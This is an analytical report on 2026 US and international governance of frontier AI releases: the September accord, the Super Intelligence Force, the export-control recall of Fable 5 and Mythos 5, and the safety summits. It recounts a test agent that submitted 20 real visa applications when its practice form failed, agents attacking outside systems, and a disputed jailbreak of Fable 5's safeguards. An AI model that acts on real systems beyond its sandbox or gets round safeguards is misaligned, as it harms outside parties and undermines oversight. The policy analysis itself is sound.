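GPT-6 Astra seems to be the only model that a developer has publicly confirmed submitting for government review. Sam Altman did not say what the government found or how long the review took. The model launched on 3 September, so a full 30 days of access would have begun on 4 August, one day after the White House finished the framework. The review was probably shorter than the 30-day maximum, unless OpenAI had started earlier under its existing agreement with CAISI. Other models may have been reviewed without an announcement, because neither the developer nor the government has to disclose a review.

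The programme was still running in November. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report based on Bloomberg's, says that participation remained voluntary and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, discussed the pre-release tests at a White House meeting on 12 November. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* adds that the NSA and CAISSI, the renamed CAISI, carry out the tests. This is weak evidence, because Emergent is a software vendor and gets the date of the meeting wrong, but the division of work would suit both agencies. Congress may find out more, as the law firm WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask CAISSI which models it has evaluated and whether its staff changes have affected its independence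 (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026).

### The White House accord of September

By September, several developers had disclosed that their agents had attacked or interfered with outside systems. The administration responded with an agreement. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits each company to four layers of control:

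1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it reveals.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

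The accord's first layer applies while the company is still training the model. The June order, Executive Order 14409, leaves out that period and concerns access shortly before release. The first layer would have been relevant to the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test.

The accord's weakness is its auditing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Six companies could hire six firms that check different things, and nobody could compare the results. Under the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditors also examine whether a company's controls operate "as intended", so a company could pass with controls that were intended to do little. None of the four layers includes a level of risk at which the company must stop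 a release.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards. They also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, language that companies often resist. If Congress wrote the four layers into law, it would have the advantage of starting from practices that the largest developers had already accepted.

### The Super Intelligence Force

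On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to work out what the government should do next. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, who became the government's personnel director in 2025. Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group also had to settle a dispute within the Cabinet, which *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described as "fiercely divided" over AI.

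*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group's first action followed an incident at Anthropic. Anthropic had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. Between May and August, it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

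The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its leaders warned that delay and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one, so enforcing the warning depends on the powers its members hold in their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC, for instance, can sue a company for unfair or deceptive practices.

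The group adopted a charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), this started the 120-day period for making recommendations, which puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027. The group commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on the risks of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biology and other research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and control of models and accountability for them. Clayton and Cairncross took charge of following up on the accord, and Michael took charge of a system through which companies would warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan reports that, according to the White House, the group did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published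 voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

Clayton sounded firmer two days after the meeting. According to MeriTalk, he said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and he used the visa applications to explain why the task force was considering mandatory incident reports. He also said that developers are responsible when their products hack into websites. The law may be less clear about who is responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubted whether American law covers an agent that acts against its instructions.

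By the 12 November meeting, the emphasis had moved from threats to incentives. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says Michael reported progress on national standards for incident reports, and the group discussed how to get banks, energy companies and similar firms to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences.

Accounts of that meeting differ on which companies the government would treat leniently. Shorouk News describes a request that agencies limit liability for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, instead describes leniency for companies whose defences an AI-powered attack has overwhelmed. Geller's version is more likely, because CNA's account also concerns the victims. The distinction matters because a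 hospital that couldn't have stopped an attack deserves more sympathy than the developer whose agent carried it out. Leniency for developers might lead to more incident reports, but it would weaken one of the few penalties for a careless release.

Either version would stay within the executive's own powers. Agencies can decide not to pursue a company for a year, but they can't stop lawsuits brought by private parties or the states. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December, and only Congress, not the task force, can extend it.

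As of early December, the task force had not announced its final recommendations. Its known proposals concern what companies should do after something goes wrong, and it has not publicly proposed that anyone outside the company approve a release.

Congress could create that power, and Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for federal authority to halt the deployment of models with catastrophic risks. Democrats will take over both houses in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If Trump vetoed such a bill and every member voted, its supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. With 56 Democratic senators in favor, they would still need eleven Republicans.

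## How Washington restricted Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law in a new way to make Anthropic withdraw two models it had just launched. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any licensing power, was then less than a month old.

### The order of 12 June

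Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public. In April Anthropic had said it needed better safeguards before it could widen access to such a capable model, and Fable 5 had them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. It also set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin for error.

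On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that people could jailbreak Anthropic's most powerful models, Axios reported. Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the company shared their report with the government. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it stood to lose money from alarm about Anthropic's models. That makes it more likely that Amazon's concern was sincere, though it doesn't show that the concern was justified.

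According to an Anthropic source who spoke to Axios, the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. Washington time the next day and told it to roll back both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", without giving details. Anthropic asked what the threat was so that it could fix the problem, but the officials held firm. The source also said that the government had helped test Fable 5 before launch and had explicitly approved its deployment.

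Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable 5. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before it gave any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The letter did not order a shutdown, and it still allowed Americans to use the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

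### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, where they met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *Exclusive / US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

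For the next four days, Anthropic could offer the version with fewer safeguards to selected customers but not bring back the safer version for the public. There was some logic to this, because a government can vet a hundred known institutions but not hundreds of millions of users. But the arrangement left Anthropic's foreign partners without the model, and European officials complained to Semafor about their new dependence on decisions in Washington.

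On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days. In his third letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick gave Anthropic's commitments as the reason (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The company had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

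Anthropic published a longer list of commitments the same day. It will let designated government partners test a new model and its safeguards before broad release if the model materially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security. It will also tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. The company promised staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

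Some of this was already happening, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. Its commitments on future models are the more important concession. Executive Order 14409 lets a developer decline to submit a model for review, but if Anthropic stops cooperating, Commerce now has a stated reason to restore the controls.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But it interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic maintains that the method gave access only to routine defensive tasks, so by its own account customers face extra refusals because of a method that wasn't dangerous.

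The government continued to influence the release of Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. In its post announcing that the controls had been lifted, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving the model to the rest of its Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad.

### The dispute over the evidence

The government did not publish its evidence or the June letters, which became public through reporters who had seen them. Lutnick's first letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. That evening, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one potential narrow jailbreak, meaning one that unlocked a specific behaviour rather than a wide range of them.

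Accounts conflict over what Amazon found. Sources told Axios that Amazon's researchers had reached portions of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that the method gave access to abilities such as finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic said that the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, but later acknowledged that Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one flaw. Whether the flaws were new is important because Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview in April largely for its ability to find unknown ones.

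Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If these results are right, Amazon's examples revealed almost no risk beyond what other models already posed, and a Chinese intelligence officer could have obtained the same help from a Chinese model.

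Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". By that Sunday, more than 40 security specialists, led by Facebook's former chief security officer Alex Stamos, had signed an open letter making a similar argument. Moussouris's assessment is more useful than the letter on this point because she had seen the report, although Anthropic chose to show it to her.

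Still, Anthropic's comparison covers only the examples in the report and doesn't show how much further someone could have gone by applying the method to harder targets. The best reason to take the warning seriously is that Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, according to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. If the safeguards were easy to defeat, Fable 5 would have been close to the product Anthropic had refused to sell.

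The available evidence suggests the safeguards weren't easy to defeat. Anthropic, UK AISI, the US government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them before launch, and by the end of June nobody had found a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers endorsed the safeguards that were in place when the department acted. Anthropic is the only public source for this, because the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

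A jailbreak of Fable 5 also doesn't explain why the department restricted Mythos 5. The partners who used Mythos 5 already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block. Semafor reported a second concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Export controls are a much more natural response to that concern. Administration officials gave Axios another explanation, that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. But the order's review was voluntary, and the agencies had not yet set it up.

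Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that some observers suspected the administration of targeting Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California later called the designation "unlawful retaliation". In a related case, a divided appeals court panel in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Neither ruling is about the June letter. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were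 worried about powerful hacking models in general, though only Anthropic received a binding order.

### The legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of products and knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Mayer Brown explains that the letter of 12 June relied on one provision of the act and one of the regulations. The argument runs roughly as follows:

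1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the act authorises the department to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The department can use it before it has written a permanent rule.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to inform a particular person or company that it needs a licence for specific exports. BIS must first find an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military intelligence in a country of concern, such as China or Russia, or serve its purposes.
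3. BIS gives this notice in an "is-informed" letter. The recipient then needs a licence even if no published rule mentions its product. Just Security says that Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. They are normally private and concern specific buyers.
4. Under the doctrine of "deemed exports", releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. Anthropic therefore needed a licence for a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office as well as for a customer in Toronto.

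These export controls apply to Fable 5 only if the model is an item under the Commerce Department's control and giving someone access to it is an export. The department had not previously claimed either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

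Earlier policy concerned model weights, the trained parameters that someone could copy and take abroad. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended controls to some weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The law is harder to apply to a model offered as a service, because the act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick's letter did not say what that item was for Fable 5.

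The claim about access is even more doubtful. When a customer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a request, the customer receives an answer, but the model's parameters stay on the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside export controls, as long as the provider did not transfer technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that BIS doesn't already have it. The bill is only weak evidence, since Congress sometimes spells out powers that agencies already have. The opinions are stronger evidence because they give BIS's own view of its rules.

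The government could reply that if a model writes a working attack for a user abroad, useful technical information has crossed the border, whether or not the parameters did. Mayer Brown mentions a similar, narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS was concerned with what the models could produce. On that reading, BIS could reasonably restrict hacking help but would have little reason to stop a Canadian from using Fable 5 to tidy up a spreadsheet.

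The licence requirement's worldwide reach is a further weakness. Section 744.22(b) covers military intelligence in a limited set of countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the department some factual basis for fearing that they will be diverted to foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for such a broad requirement on that ground.

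In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked the department whether it had completed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the act requires before officials identify an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked which technical evaluations it had used, whether it had tested every developer's models against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access.

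### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Some of Legion's developers work in Canada, and the order had cut them off immediately. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* quotes Legion's description of the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary order against enforcement.

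*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 7 July 2026) reported that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims days after the department lifted the controls. The case ended without a decision on whether a model is controlled technology or whether remote access is an export. The department can make the same argument again, and the next company to receive such a letter will have no precedent to cite in response.

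Such a company may also prefer to negotiate, because even with a good legal case it might lose more from a long fight than from promising to cooperate. Anthropic had recently filed confidentially to go public, and Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the offering.

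### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, those of Sean Cairncross (cybersecurity) and Michael Kratsios (science and technology), asked the company to limit the model to a small group of partners while the administration built its testing framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

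OpenAI began the limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Anthropic got permission to restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations. About 20 organisations received GPT-5.6, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a newsletter article on the release. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote that it had shared their participation with the government, whereas Axios and the newsletter describe them as government-approved. Telling officials who the partners are concedes much less than letting officials choose them, and OpenAI's wording does not make clear how much influence the government had over the selection.

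OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest way to a wider release, but it objected to the process. In its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the company said that this sort of government access process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

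This was legally correct for OpenAI. No letter bound the company, and it could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any known rule. But Commerce had just taken a competitor's model off the market. *Fable 6 The Return of the King* quotes a post Lutnick wrote when the controls on Fable 5 ended, which said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. OpenAI would have been unwise to treat the White House's request as optional.

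### A release power without published criteria

The two cases show that a government can stop a release without a preclearance law. Washington stopped one release with an unannounced licence requirement and limited the other by asking the developer. Neither developer could have looked up beforehand what level of hacking ability, or what weakness in its safeguards, would lead the government to intervene.

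There is a decent argument for acting this way in an emergency. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, attackers could have used it against hospitals and banks within hours, while a public rulemaking takes months. Officials also couldn't publish the method without spreading it. Neither model was open-weight, so Anthropic could cut off access the same evening and restore it later. If a suspension is mistaken, customers lose some weeks of use, which may be a small loss compared with a successful attack on a power grid. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass defended the department's speed to Semafor, saying it had protected security and American leadership in AI "in just two weeks".

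That argument justifies the first few days better than the full 18 days. On the first evening, Anthropic said publicly that other models could do what Amazon had demonstrated. The government could have checked this quickly by giving the same tasks to a few other models. It has never said what it found, or why Fable 5 remained a danger for another two and a half weeks.

The suspension also had security drawbacks. Stamos and his co-signatories argued that it took the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it. Anthropic objected that no developer can currently rule out every narrow jailbreak, so a government that consistently recalled models on this ground would halt nearly all new releases. This argument is persuasive if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claims, but weak if the model had a serious hole in its safeguards.

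Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch and, according to its source, had received approval, but it lost the model three days later. Developers may conclude that voluntary review offers them little protection. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to secure its own AI supply.

Anthropic protested against the order but said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest in demanding procedure because it was about to lose a product, but its complaint is hard to dismiss when even members of Congress had to write to the department to ask which rule it was applying.

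Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. The government should be wary of adopting a scale written by the companies it would apply to, especially since this one would help Anthropic's side in a recent dispute. Still, these are the right things to measure, and officials could have asked Anthropic and Amazon about them on the afternoon of 12 June.

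## The AI safety summits, and how they differ from executive orders on release

In June 2026 one government restricted the models of two companies based in its own country. Since 2023 governments have also sought common ground on frontier AI at international summits at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The summits have not produced a treaty or any power to stop a launch. Their most important result for release decisions came in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold.

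### Bletchley: testing by outsiders

Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration assigns developers of unusually powerful AI systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing those systems. It leaves risk policy to each country and has no rule on when a model may be released to the public.

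On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and the main Western developers made a more specific agreement without China. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed on the need to assess the risks of new models "before and after they are deployed". Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their own countries. They also planned to share results, where safe, with other countries where a model would be deployed. Britain launched UK AISI as its contribution.

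The UK government presented the agreement as a move away from leaving the judgement of a model's safety "solely with the companies". It did this for testing but left the decision to release with the companies, because it has no procedure for a model that does badly in testing. It also doesn't specify which models a company must hand over, or when. By April 2024, three of four developers had not given UK AISI the pre-release access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

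The agreement gave the leading role to the country where a developer builds its models. For most of the strongest Western models, that country is the United States, so Britain had set up an institute to test models that were mainly another government's responsibility. This caused little trouble while the two governments agreed.

### Seoul: a promise not to deploy

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It would continue only if it judged the remaining risk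 to be below those thresholds. "In the extreme", if no safeguards could achieve this, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company also had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit.

Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for its model to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Tests show that the model can do this with its safeguards off. The company adds refusals and classifiers, tests again, and finds that novices no longer get useful help. It may then release the model. But it has promised to hold the model back for as long as a simple jailbreak still works.

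This is stronger than anything in Executive Order 14409, which sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop. But the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges the safeguards. The signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they didn't appoint anyone to do it.

Governments have an advisory role under the Seoul text. Companies should set thresholds with input from trusted actors, including "as appropriate" their home governments, defined as those of the countries where they have their headquarters. Companies should also consider outside evaluations by independent testers, their home governments and other bodies those governments "deem appropriate". An American company could therefore follow the Seoul text while giving UK AISI nothing, if the US government didn't consider the institute an appropriate tester.

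The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU described two kinds of severe risk in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). A model might help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards.

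A shared threshold would have fixed the main weakness in the companies' promise, because a developer could no longer pass by raising its own limit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes the ministers' agreement as the first to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. However, the ministers stated only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, which did not commit them to producing any. China attended the ministerial meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex (2024), so a Chinese company had signed up to thresholds that its government had not agreed to help define.

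### Paris and New Delhi: the subject changes

Governments did not agree on shared thresholds at the Paris summit. There was more progress on the scientific part of the Seoul agenda, as an international group of experts published its full report on the safety of advanced AI a few weeks before the summit. But the summit's political statement focused on other subjects. Transformer's *Leaked* found that a draft barely mentioned AI risks, and experts called the draft a wasted opportunity.

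According to Business Standard, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the Paris summit's final statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech at the summit to attack excessive regulation. The British government, which had started the summits to discuss dangerous models, complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

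A year later in New Delhi, the United States, Britain and China were among the 87 countries that endorsed the declaration, which was easy to endorse because it committed them to very little. On security, the governments at the AI Impact Summit (2026) recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. The declaration has nothing on testing before release, risk thresholds or withholding a model.

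The companies also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI among the signatories. One commitment concerns anonymised data on how people use AI, to help governments study its effects on jobs and skills, according to IAPP's *Notes from Asia-Pacific region*. The other is to strengthen evaluations in more languages. This could affect release decisions, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Telugu, but neither commitment gives a company a reason to delay a launch.

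The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the summits' focus gradually broadened from the existential risks of frontier systems at Bletchley to the practical effects of AI in New Delhi. The change is defensible, because most countries have no frontier developer and can't influence a release in California, but all of them have workers and public services that AI will affect. Still, the governments never finished the narrower job they set themselves in Seoul of setting thresholds for frontier models, and those models became much more capable in the meantime.

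The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. Safety is back on the agenda, but using a model safely is a different matter from deciding whether to release it. Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will run the preparations, for which the Swiss government has planned nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*.

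### How well companies kept the Seoul commitments

The commitment to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. By February 2025, twenty organisations had signed up to the commitments, up from the original sixteen, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an American research group that measures what AI models can do, counted twelve of the twenty with a published framework, including the best-known American developers. xAI had published only a draft by the Paris deadline, which applied to unspecified future models, and published a final version in August 2025.

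Publishing a safety framework is an easy standard to meet. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

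The scores are low partly because the study used a stricter standard than the Seoul promise, which did not commit anyone to managing AI like a nuclear plant. The study also grades written policies, and a company can behave better or worse than its policy. But two of the gaps it found in nearly every framework concern the central part of the Seoul promise. Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or specify capability thresholds at which they would pause development. Without these details, an outsider can't tell when a company should have stopped.

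A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the same difficulty. Google launched the model in March 2025 and published safety information weeks later. That August, *Time* reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge, while Google said it was honouring its commitments. The lawmakers were right that a safety report is much less useful after a launch. But the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing test results, so Google could argue that it had complied with the wording.

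The promise to stop has weakened too. When Anthropic removed its pause pledge in February 2026, it made stopping depend partly on whether it had a lead over its competitors. The Seoul text contains no exception for competition. It lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly, as Anthropic did, but this is hard to read as permission to drop the outcome the approach was meant to achieve. OpenAI's policy raises the same problem because it lets the company lower its requirements after a rival's release.

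When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, neither company attributed its decision to a model crossing one of its published thresholds. The developers were sometimes more cautious than their written rules required, which is good for safety but doesn't show that the Seoul mechanism works.

### What the national institutes have tested together

Ten countries and the EU also agreed in Seoul to form a network of public testing bodies. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they planned to share information about models and build evaluations together, on a basis of "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and has carried out three joint exercises:

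- For the first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model. They examined its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it should have relied on a supplied text.
- For the Paris summit, Singapore led tests of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, from English and French to Farsi and Kiswahili. The testers used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in five categories of harm. They found that safeguards varied in strength between languages, and that automated graders did not always agree with human ones.
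- In mid-2025 the institutes moved on to agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Their main interest was in how to run such tests, more than in how particular models scored.

This groundwork is useful because two governments can't rely on each other's results if a small difference in the instructions or the grading changes the score. But none of the three exercises reviewed the safety of a new model before its launch. Llama 3.1 had been available to download for about four months when the first exercise took place.

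In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published the results after each launch, four weeks later for the Claude model. The joint reviews depended on trust between the two governments and on each company's consent, and the wider network of institutes had no right to see either model.

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits the word "safety", as do the current names of the British and American institutes. The commitment to openness has also weakened. The American centre stopped publishing its assessments, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why, the Associated Press reports.

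### The dispute over British access in 2026

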